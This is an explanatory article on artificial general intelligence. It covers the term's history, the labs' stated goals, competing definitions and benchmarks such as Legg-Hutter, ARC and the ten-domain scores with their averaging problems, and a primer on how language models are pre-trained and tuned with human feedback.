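# Artificial general intelligence: the goal of AI research, the warnings about it and the doubts about when it will come

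## Where the goal of general intelligence came from and who pursues it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Researchers have hoped to build one since the 1950s, and several large technology companies now say that this is their purpose. People close to those companies, including the investor Ian Hogarth in 2023, have warned that such a machine could transform or destroy the human world. Its builders expect it to cure diseases and make the economy much richer, while many researchers think it is far off or the wrong goal. People also disagree about whether it already exists. When OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released its model Astra in September 2026, it suggested that AGI might have arrived or be very near. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, replied that AGI arrived years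 ago by some older definitions, but that by others today's systems still lack essential abilities.

### The basic terms

A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large set of adjustable numbers rather than from rules a programmer wrote. An email spam filter is one example. Training is the process of finding good values for those numbers. To train a spam filter, engineers run it on messages that people have already marked as junk or wanted, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers after each wrong guess until the filter also sorts new mail well.

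Developers make the models behind chatbots through the same kind of process on a vastly larger scale. OpenAI (2023) divided it into two stages in a set of introductory slides. In pre-training, the model learns from a huge body of data to predict and to solve problems. In post-training, developers adjust it towards what people want, partly with human feedback on its answers.

Narrow AI means a system for one kind of task, however well it does it. Musser's example is the pocket calculator, which beats any human at arithmetic and can do nothing else. An AGI would be able to do many kinds of work, such as keeping accounts and drafting contracts, and to learn an unfamiliar job without an engineer rebuilding it first.

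Superintelligence is a step beyond general intelligence. It means a machine far better than the best people at almost every intellectual task. A chess program on an ordinary phone is already far better than the world champion, but only at chess. A superintelligence would also be far better than the best mathematicians and lawyers at their work.

The term "transformative AI" covers any AI whose effect on society is as large as that of the agricultural or industrial revolution, whatever its abilities. The steam engine remade ordinary working life without having any intelligence. Similarly, a collection of narrow AI systems might transform the economy without any of them being an AGI. An AGI might also change little if it cost too much to run.

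### The first ambition and the retreat from it

AI research has aimed at general intelligence since the field began. In 1955 the computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, based on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. Two of OpenAI's founders, Brockman and Sutskever, still trace their aim to that proposal and quote its conjecture in *The OpenAI Mission* as the founding vision of AI. The pioneers expected quick results. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky predicted in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be solved within a generation.

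Early researchers went wrong partly because they thought that solving tasks like chess would lead them to the methods behind human-level intelligence, as OpenAI (2015) recalled in the post that announced the company. The solution to chess turned out to be a search through an enormous number of moves, which was far less useful elsewhere than they had hoped.

By the early 1970s it was clear that researchers had badly underestimated the difficulty, and funding agencies began to press for useful applications instead. Funding returned in the 1980s, when Japan launched its ten-year Fifth Generation project, whose goals included a computer able to carry on a casual conversation. Confidence collapsed again at the end of the decade, and the Japanese project never met its goals.

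The researchers who stayed learnt to promise less. Through the 1990s mainstream AI did well commercially and academically by working on separate problems with checkable results, such as speech recognition. Many researchers avoided the phrase "human-level" for fear of looking like dreamers. Ben Goertzel, who later did the most to spread the term AGI, told Musser that if you even talked about building real thinking machines in those years, “people thought you were a nutcase”.

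### How the goal got its name, and then its money

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which warned that new technologies might upset the balance between armed states. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. He argued that if advanced AI fully automated military production, two roughly equal rivals would each feel pressure to begin a build-up before the other did, and that at high levels of armament the advantage would go to whoever struck first.

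AI researchers seem to have come up with the same term independently of Gubrud. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel knew their provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends to ask for alternatives. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested Artificial General Intelligence. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only a few years later, when someone pointed it out to him.

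Goertzel did not love the term "artificial general intelligence", but he preferred it to the alternatives. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for much the same idea. This implied that all other work was "weak AI", which was an odd description of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten the world chess champion. Philosophers were also already using "strong AI" for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. An advantage of the new term was that it recalled the "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel admitted that "general" overstates things, because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

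A small community formed around the label. It held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 and its first full conference in Memphis in 2008, and has met every year since. For a while, there was little other activity under the label.

The idea then attracted serious funding. Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, with the aim of building general intelligence, and Google bought the company in 2014. OpenAI followed in December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others. Its founders thought the old goal was worth another try because of deep learning. Instead of writing a new method by hand for each problem, engineers now built a structure that the data could shape into many different methods, and this approach had given outstanding results on images, translation and speech. The founders called the systems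 of 2015 impressive but narrow, and thought that as the constraints fell away AI would, in the extreme case, match people on virtually every intellectual task.

Their announcement uses the phrase "human-level AI" rather than "AGI", but "AGI" is central to the Charter that OpenAI published in 2018. *The AGI Mythology*, a critique of the industry from the AI Now Institute, argues that companies such as OpenAI seized on the term in the 2010s, first as shorthand for a machine to rival human intelligence and later as a marketing device. The timing fits this account. It also gets some support from the essay that Brockman and Sutskever wrote on the AGI mission, which dates from the day OpenAI announced a new legal structure that it wanted especially so that it could raise more capital. The charge fits DeepMind less well, since Legg proposed the name about eight years before he had a company to promote.

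### What the laboratories say they are building

OpenAI's mission, according to its Charter, is to ensure that AGI “benefits all of humanity”. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also promises in the Charter that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that rival and start helping it, typically once the rival has a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

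In April, Altman (2026) restated OpenAI's mission in *Our principles*, leaving out the promise and giving the goal as putting “truly general AI” into the hands of as many people as possible. Euronews (2026) probably went too far in taking this to mean that OpenAI is less concerned with AGI than it used to be. AGI gets less room in the new text, but the mission is the same, and in June OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* listed a personal AGI for everyone on Earth among the company's goals.

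Altman seems to have lost patience with the term AGI. In a livestream covered by TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, he called it “hugely overloaded” and said he would rather define a true automated AI researcher and aim to have one by March 2028 than look for a definition of AGI that satisfies everyone. The change is partly one of vocabulary, since OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) presents the automated researcher as part of the same AGI mission.

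In November 2026 OpenAI added an upper limit to its aims. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argued that a system vastly beyond human understanding may be beyond human control even if it is perfectly aligned, meaning that it pursues exactly the aims its makers intend. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people's own abilities grow. They proposed perplexity and other tests as a yardstick. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains perplexity as a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over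 its future. Altman described the proposal as a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

Google DeepMind is still pursuing AGI after a change of chief. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff in August 2026 that Hassabis would hand over the daily running of the laboratory, become its chair and focus on the future of AGI. Hassabis wrote that he had worked towards AGI all his life and now felt it was “close at hand”. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reiterated in a November interview with the *Financial Times* that AGI remained DeepMind's guiding ambition, according to Mathur (2026) in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) includes the caveat that AGI has no universally agreed definition. Legg also remains at DeepMind, and Curi (2026), in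 *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, reported in September that he is managing editor of a new institute for research and debate on what AGI would do to society.

Of the laboratory chiefs, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, most openly dislikes the term "AGI". He prefers "powerful AI" and finds "AGI" imprecise and laden with “sci-fi baggage and hype”, a phrase the blog post *Comments on "Machines of Loving Grace" by Dario Amodei* quotes from his 2024 essay. Business Insider also quotes him as “often turned off” by company leaders who talk as if it were their mission to bring about the post-AGI world single-handedly, like a prophet leading people to salvation. He thinks it is dangerous to see practical technical goals in religious terms.

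Amodei objects to the term and its tone, but has little objection to the idea itself. Fortune (2026) reported that he expects a “country of geniuses in a data center”, possibly within one to two years of January 2026. He also writes in grand terms himself, describing humanity in *The Adolescence of Technology* as entering a rite of passage and about to receive “almost unimaginable power”.

In 2024 Business Insider listed Meta, the owner of Facebook, with Google as working towards the same goal as OpenAI. Meta has since adopted a more ambitious term, and in July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter that promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, has told interviewers in China that his company is also pursuing AGI.

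All of these are companies, and AGI is more clearly their goal than the goal of AI research as a whole. Universities and firms still heavily fund the work on separate problems that took over in the 1990s, and someone who works on speech recognition or online shopping recommendations doesn't need a view about AGI. Even Hassabis holds that the first use of AI should be to improve human health, and he still runs Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, alongside his new post. The companies' aim has more influence than their number would suggest because they can spend so much. Mathur puts Alphabet's expected spending on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026 at around $205 billion, though some of that presumably serves its search and cloud customers whether or not it leads to AGI.

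## How AGI is defined and measured

Altman had good reason to call the term AGI overloaded. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, some people define AGI by test results and others by a machine's inner workings or its effect on the economy. A machine could meet one of these definitions and fail another. Forecasts also depend on the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares two answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put such machines to work.

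### Reward across every possible environment

The most abstract definition comes from Shane Legg, who had earlier proposed the name AGI, and his doctoral supervisor Marcus Hutter. In 2007 they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that observes and acts, whether it is a person, an animal or a program. Legg and Hutter turned the idea into a formula that gives any agent a single score, which they called its universal intelligence:

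Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing the next action from everything it has observed so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. It takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate.
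- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment.
- Υ is the agent's score, the sum of its expected rewards after each has been multiplied by the weight 2^(−K(μ)).

The weight halves with each extra bit in an environment's program, so simple environments count for far more than complicated ones. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, while one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about 1/1,000,000. An agent therefore gains about as much from raising its reward in the 10-bit environment by a thousandth of the maximum as from raising it from zero to the maximum in the 20-bit one.

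Nobody can compute this score. Finding K for an environment requires showing that no shorter program simulates it. Some shorter programs may run forever without revealing whether they do, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. The sum also covers infinitely many environments. Researchers can estimate the score by testing an agent on a sample of simple environments, but the estimate depends on the sample and on the programming language used to measure K.

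Even a perfect estimate would not tell you whether a machine is an AGI, because the formula gives a score but no threshold. The weights also fit human concerns poorly. A program that simulated an accounts department would be extremely long, so competence there would add almost nothing to an agent's score. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, value the formula for its precision and for not requiring a machine to resemble a person, but object that it ignores the resource limits any real intelligence faces. They compare it with a 2019 definition by the AI researcher Pei Wang, who includes those limits by describing intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources.

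### How efficiently a system learns

In 2019 François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, raised a related objection to measuring intelligence by skill alone. With enough data or special-purpose engineering, a developer can make a system skilled at almost any fixed task. Suppose two systems play a new card game equally well, one after twenty games and the other after ten million. A test of skill would give them the same score, but the system that needed twenty games is much better at learning.

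Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. On this view, an AGI would learn unfamiliar tasks about as efficiently as people do. He designed his ARC puzzles to test for this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Memorised answers should be of little use because each puzzle has its own rule.

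The definition is hard to apply to a model trained on much of the internet, because nobody knows exactly how much relevant experience the model has had. The puzzles may also test more than learning. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, describe an engineer's experiment in which models did much worse on enlarged versions of ARC puzzles, although the logic stayed the same and people would hardly notice the change. Some of the models' failures may therefore come from trouble reading the grid, in which case the score understates their ability to find the rule.

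A system that is efficient with examples can still use a lot of electricity. OpenAI's earlier model o3 needed about $30 of computing per puzzle in an efficient mode and up to about $3,000 in a less efficient one, according to Chollet's figures in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*.

### Paid work

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that “outperform humans at most economically valuable work”, regardless of how they learn. To meet this definition, a system would have to do whole jobs better than people, with little supervision, across most of the economy. A program that drafted superb contracts but needed a lawyer to plan the work and deal with the client would not qualify.

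The definition based on doing real jobs is the most practical. Real jobs include awkward customers, missing information and contradictory instructions, which exam questions usually leave out. A developer would also find it hard to prepare a system for most jobs in the economy by training it on the answers.

The word "most" is ambiguous because it could be measured by wages or by number of workers. If office staff were 45% of a country's workers but earned 65% of all wages, an AI that outperformed every one of them would meet the definition by wages but not by number of workers. Fletcher and Khan point out that "humans" is just as vague, since it could mean the best person at each job, an average person or one picked at random. The wording also doesn't exclude physical work, so a machine without a body might not qualify until there are good robots.

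Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed an "Economic Turing Test", which Fletcher and Khan describe. An AI agent does a job for a trial period and passes if the employer then hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann's threshold for transformative AI, a term he prefers to AGI, is a pass in half of all jobs, weighted by money. The term suits the test because a hiring decision is evidence of a machine's usefulness and only indirect evidence of its range of abilities.

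What counts as AGI under an economic definition also changes with the economy. When machines take over a kind of work, its price usually falls, and its share of all the work people pay for may fall too. A system might therefore outperform people at most of the work that was valuable in 2018, but not at most of the work that is valuable by the time it is built. Sarma and colleagues use a definition close to the Charter's but without the requirement of autonomy. It requires only that systems can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. This is easier to test, but it would include a system that needed a person to assign every task and combine the results.

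### When the definition is a term in a contract

OpenAI's definition of AGI has mattered most in the company's dealings with Microsoft. Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI under an agreement that let it benefit from OpenAI's technology but not from AGI. Microsoft would therefore lose something valuable when OpenAI achieved AGI, so the two companies needed to know what would count as AGI.

According to leaked documents that Fletcher and Khan cite, the agreed threshold for declaring AGI was $100 billion in profits generated by OpenAI's technology. Profit can be counted, but it is a bad measure of intelligence. A system that surpassed every living scientist wouldn't qualify if OpenAI gave it away and made no profit, while a hugely popular chatbot that couldn't learn a new job might eventually qualify. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, make the same objection with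 the iPhone, which has earned billions without being generally intelligent. Fletcher and Khan add that it isn't clear what it would mean for an AGI, rather than the company that sells it, to "generate" a profit.

The threshold makes more sense as protection for an investor. Without it, OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's benefits by announcing AGI early. In October 2025 the companies agreed instead that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI, and that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Fletcher and Khan suspect that such a threshold encourages delay and vagueness about what the systems can do. That seems right for Microsoft, which gained from a late declaration, but OpenAI had an interest in declaring AGI early. The panel also leaves the argument unsettled, because the experts still have to decide what "most economically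 valuable work" means.

The same ambiguity has reached the courts. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk claimed that GPT-4 and two of its successors were already a form of AGI. Few researchers would accept that, but the claim shows how a loose definition can help someone challenge a contract.

### Levels of skill and breadth

A yes-or-no test has to draw its line somewhere, and Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to avoid this in *Levels of AGI* in 2023. They rated systems on both skill and breadth. The scale of skill compares a system with adults who have the relevant training:

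| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A system's breadth is either narrow or general. A chess program can be superhuman but still narrow. Morris and colleagues rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only "emerging". A "competent AGI" would match the median skilled adult at most mental tasks, including learning new skills. Physical tasks don't count. A system also doesn't have to be in use to qualify, so a laboratory could have an AGI that had no effect on the economy.

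The scheme makes it easier for people to say how they disagree about present systems. One person may think the systems are broad but mediocre, and another that they are excellent at some tasks. The scheme is less helpful in deciding who is right, because Morris and colleagues did not fix the list of tasks. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, finds their phrase "a wide range" of tasks vague, and Fletcher and Khan ask which tasks should count and how to sample them. Without a fixed list, developers and critics could each choose tasks that support their own view of a model.

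A scheme of levels can also fail to require breadth. The consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes four stages and places OpenAI's Astra at the lowest, "competent AGI". Forrester defines AGI as software that acts on goals across domains by learning new skills, working with people and machines, and building tools. Its lowest stage requires a system to carry out related tasks over several days, notice gaps in its own knowledge and refine its actions through memory and self-criticism. But the system need only be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision, so it could qualify in a single line of work. Forrester also concedes that Astra loses what it learns when a session ends, a weakness that counts most heavily in the next definition.

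### Ten human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues supplied the missing list of tasks in October 2025. They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this testable they turned to psychologists, who have spent more than a century giving people batteries of mental tests and working out which results go together. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory sorts these results into broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, each made up of narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it into ten domains and gave each one 10% of the total. They then scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

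| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history and culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to understanding long documents | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding information in mind and changing it | 2% | 4% |
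| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Understanding speech, rhythm and music, and speaking naturally | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
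| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The tests of memory storage are tasks that most co-workers could do. In one, the system must summarise the ending of a novel draft that the user showed it the day before. In another, it must format a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. Both models scored zero. Developers work around the problem by giving a model long records of earlier work to reread, but Hendrycks and colleagues say this only hides the weakness. They argue that it is costly and will not work for jobs that need weeks of accumulated experience.

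The definition's main strength is that it is much easier to dispute than "a wide range of tasks", because anyone can look at a particular test and argue that GPT-5 deserved more or fewer points. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately describe tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, because a fixed set usually covers too little of the ability it is meant to test. This also lets graders use the best tests available at the time. However, people have to do the grading themselves, and different graders may arrive at different totals.

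The ten scores also overlap. Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when they received the puzzles as written descriptions instead of pictures. GPT-5 therefore probably lost marks for reasoning partly because it processes images poorly. It lost more marks for the same weakness under vision, working memory and speed, so its total of 57% may count that weakness several times.

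Some critics think that the list leaves out what matters most. The forum post *a bad definition of agi* describes a model that made a requested change and, only when asked afterwards, said the change was not a good idea. The post compares this to a hairdresser who gives you exactly the cut you asked for and then tells you it looks awful. According to the post, models lack something most people have, though nobody has yet defined it. A single anecdote is weak evidence, and a later model might well object before making the change. But none of the ten domains directly tests whether a system volunteers a warning at the right moment.

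The scores are becoming dated, since the latest that Hendrycks and colleagues have published is for GPT-5, a model from August 2025. Khoja has since said, in a note on his essay with Hiscott, that newer models make him more confident that AI will score at least 95% within a few years, but he did not give a new total.

### Why the choice of average matters

Hendrycks and colleagues calculate their total as the arithmetic mean of the ten domain scores. A future system that scored 100% in nine domains and 0% in long-term memory storage would have an arithmetic mean of 90%. Its geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would be 0% because one of the scores is zero.

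The geometric mean is the better measure of generality. A general system has no gap that would keep it from ordinary intellectual work, and extra skill at mathematics doesn't make up for being unable to remember yesterday's instructions. The system that scores 90% without this ability would do superb work one day and have to start the job again the next. Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example as a warning about their own total. They say such a system would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing its ten separate scores along with the total.

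Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, develops the objection to the arithmetic mean. It assumes that strength in one ability can compensate for weakness in another, whereas people's abilities depend on each other. Poor working memory, for example, holds back reasoning and learning. Fourati also considers the harmonic mean, which drops even more steeply when one score is low. For the invented system, the three means change as follows when its memory improves and the other nine domains stay at 100%:

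| Memory score | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% | 9% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The means give a perfect system the same score and give nearly the same score to one with a single moderate weakness. They differ mainly in how they score systems with severe gaps. Khoja's threshold of 95% is therefore more demanding than it looks, since no system can reach it with any domain below 50%. The dispute over averages is mainly about how to describe systems on the way to AGI, such as GPT-5, rather than about where AGI begins.

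The table also shows a flaw in the geometric mean. Raising the memory score from 0% to 1% raises the mean by 63 points, although a system that remembers one thing in a hundred is hardly more useful than one that remembers nothing. A small grading error could therefore determine whether a system gets a respectable score or zero.

Fourati prevents the collapse by replacing each zero with a millionth, but the replacement itself strongly affects the result. His results table lists GPT-5's geometric mean as 16%, although he describes it in the text as near zero and the true figure is exactly zero. If he had used a trillionth instead, the 16% would have fallen to about 4%.

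The geometric mean also depends on how you divide the abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues treat storing memories and retrieving them as separate domains, in which GPT-5 scored 0% and 40%. Merging them into one memory domain, scored at 20%, raises GPT-5's geometric mean from zero to about 54%, but its arithmetic mean only from 57% to 61%. Fourati shows that splitting a domain into its subskills can lower the score. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning includes a zero for adapting to unstated rules, and a weighted geometric mean of the subskills, using his stand-in for zero, gives 19% for that domain.

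Another problem is that some abilities matter more than others. A person who has been deaf from birth might score zero for auditory processing, and the geometric mean would put their general intelligence at zero, which is absurd because deaf people do every kind of intellectual work by other means. Long-term memory is harder to replace, so a zero there is much stronger evidence that a system isn't general. The geometric mean works best when every ability on the list is essential, and Hendrycks and colleagues' list doesn't quite meet that condition.

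Fourati's own solution combines many kinds of average. He raises each score to some power p, takes the ordinary average, and then reverses the power. This gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1, the harmonic mean when p is −1, and the geometric mean as p approaches 0. He then averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. He finds it encouraging that the 24% is close to GPT-5's score on a later set of ARC puzzles, but this is weak support, since two percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance. His measure is a reasonable compromise, but it is hard to say what a system that scores 24% can do.

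### A profile with no total

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to *Levels of AGI*, also divides intelligence into ten faculties but gives no total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to use several of these together.

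They object that neither Chollet's measure nor that of Hendrycks and colleagues covers the full breadth of human thought or compares machines with people rigorously enough. They propose giving the same tests, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a large sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The questions would stay private so that developers couldn't train their systems on them, and an outside party would check the results. A system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of the sample that it beats.

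Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median in all ten faculties as likely to do well in many real situations. This is close to what Legg, a co-author of the paper, calls minimal AGI, a system that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Most people would not meet this standard. If the ten faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all of them. The real share is higher because people who do well in one faculty tend to do well in others. A machine could therefore fail the test even if its abilities were no more uneven than those of most people it was compared with.

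In other ways the standard is lenient. The sample consists of ordinary adults, whereas *Levels of AGI* compared systems with people skilled at the task. The median adult can't prepare a company's tax return, so a system could outperform the median adult and still be no use to an accountant. Burnell and colleagues are aware of the difference and also want tests of real jobs.

So far the scheme is only a plan, and its published profiles describe hypothetical systems. Good tests are most lacking for the faculties in which machines may be weakest. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

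The plan also differs from that of Hendrycks and colleagues in what it tests. Burnell and colleagues would assess a whole system with its built-in tools, because customers use the whole system and its parts are often impossible to separate. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a search tool can hide a bad memory. An assistant that kept good notes on its work might therefore pass a memory test under DeepMind's approach and still score poorly under theirs. Neither approach is plainly wrong, since people also rely on notebooks. Burnell and colleagues concede that if a system can look up historical events during a test of what it remembers, the test measures how well it searches. They say the people it is compared with should at least have the same tools.

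## How generative AI works and how it differs from AGI

The models behind today's chatbots normally can't remember a conversation on their own because of how developers make them, so it is hard to say whether a system's notes should count as memory. These models are a form of generative AI. The glossary entry *generative artificial intelligence* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term as models that emulate the structure and characteristics of their input data to produce new content, such as text, images or audio. The best-known kind is the large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems.

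A neural network consists of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between these units, called weights. Most leading models use a design called the transformer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts, the transformer's main advantage is attention, a mechanism that helps the model focus on the most relevant parts of its input.

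### Prediction and generation

Developers first cut the training text into tokens, which are common words and pieces of words. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) introduced a popular way of choosing them. The procedure starts with single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in the text, turns the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. In English, "t" and "h" might merge early into "th", which might later merge with "e" to make "the". Starting with 100 characters and making 30,000 merges gives a vocabulary of 30,100 tokens. A rare word such as "kettlebells" may stay in several pieces, so the model can handle words that were not in its training text.

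In pre-training, the model guesses the next token again and again across an enormous amount of text. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Nobody has to label the text, because the token that actually comes next is the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives the standard formula for the model's error, or loss. For a single passage it is:

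L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over every position i from 1 to n

- n is the number of tokens in the passage.
- xᵢ is the token that actually appears at position i.
- p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave that token after receiving all the tokens before it.
- L is the loss, or the average penalty per token, here with natural logarithms.

Suppose the passage is "She put the kettle on the table". To keep the sum small, treat words as tokens and imagine that the model considers only three candidates for the last one:

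| Candidate | Probability | Loss if this word is right |
|---|---|---|
| stove | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| table | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| floor | 0.2 | 1.61 |

The right word is "table", so the loss at this position is −log 0.3, or about 1.20. If the model had given "table" only a 1% chance, the loss would have been 4.61. The training procedure calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. This makes "table" slightly more probable after similar words. Its probability shouldn't reach 100%, because in other passages the kettle goes on the stove.

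Perplexity, which Altman and Brockman proposed as one yardstick for limiting superintelligence, is the number e raised to the power of the average loss. An average loss of 1.20 gives a perplexity of about 3.3, roughly the uncertainty of choosing between three or four equally likely tokens.

Predicting text well requires more than knowledge of spelling and grammar. For example, a model that can add is better at predicting the last line of a worked sum. *RLP* (2025), which proposes an addition to the standard training method, says that next-token prediction produces knowledge of grammar, meaning and usage that carries over to many tasks. Some researchers argue that mastering language brings general ability, while others argue that the models handle the form of language without its meaning.

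After training, the model generates text by the same kind of guessing. A program picks one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. In the kettle example, it would pick "stove" half the time. This random draw is one reason the same question can get different answers. Developers can make the choice less random by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which raises "stove" from 50% to 66% and cuts "floor" from 20% to 11%.

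Many image generators use a different method called diffusion. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture, anything from light speckling to complete static, and the network estimates the added noise. The loss is typically the average squared difference between the estimate and the actual noise. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure static, removes part of the noise that the network estimates, and repeats this until an image appears. The training pictures come with captions, so a user's description, such as "a lighthouse in fog", can steer each step.

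### Training on instructions and rewards

A language model fresh from pre-training continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. If you ask it for the capital of Peru, it may reply with four more geography questions, because many web pages contain quizzes. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI turned its model GPT-3 into one that followed instructions, called InstructGPT:

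1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained the model to reproduce them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, using about 33,000 prompts in all. OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers they would prefer.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored the answers. An algorithm then adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

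The first stage still uses next-token prediction. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes it as the same exercise as pre-training, but on a smaller and better set of text. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and gets rewards for good results. The reward applies to a whole answer, so training can favour an answer that nobody wrote. NIST's definition emphasises emulating data, so it fits pre-training better than this stage.

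After the extra training, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's weights. These contractors' preferences had shaped the model, but a separate group who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. In tasks where the answer should have relied only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the extra training made the model worse at some standard tests, including translation from French, until OpenAI mixed some of the original pre-training back in.

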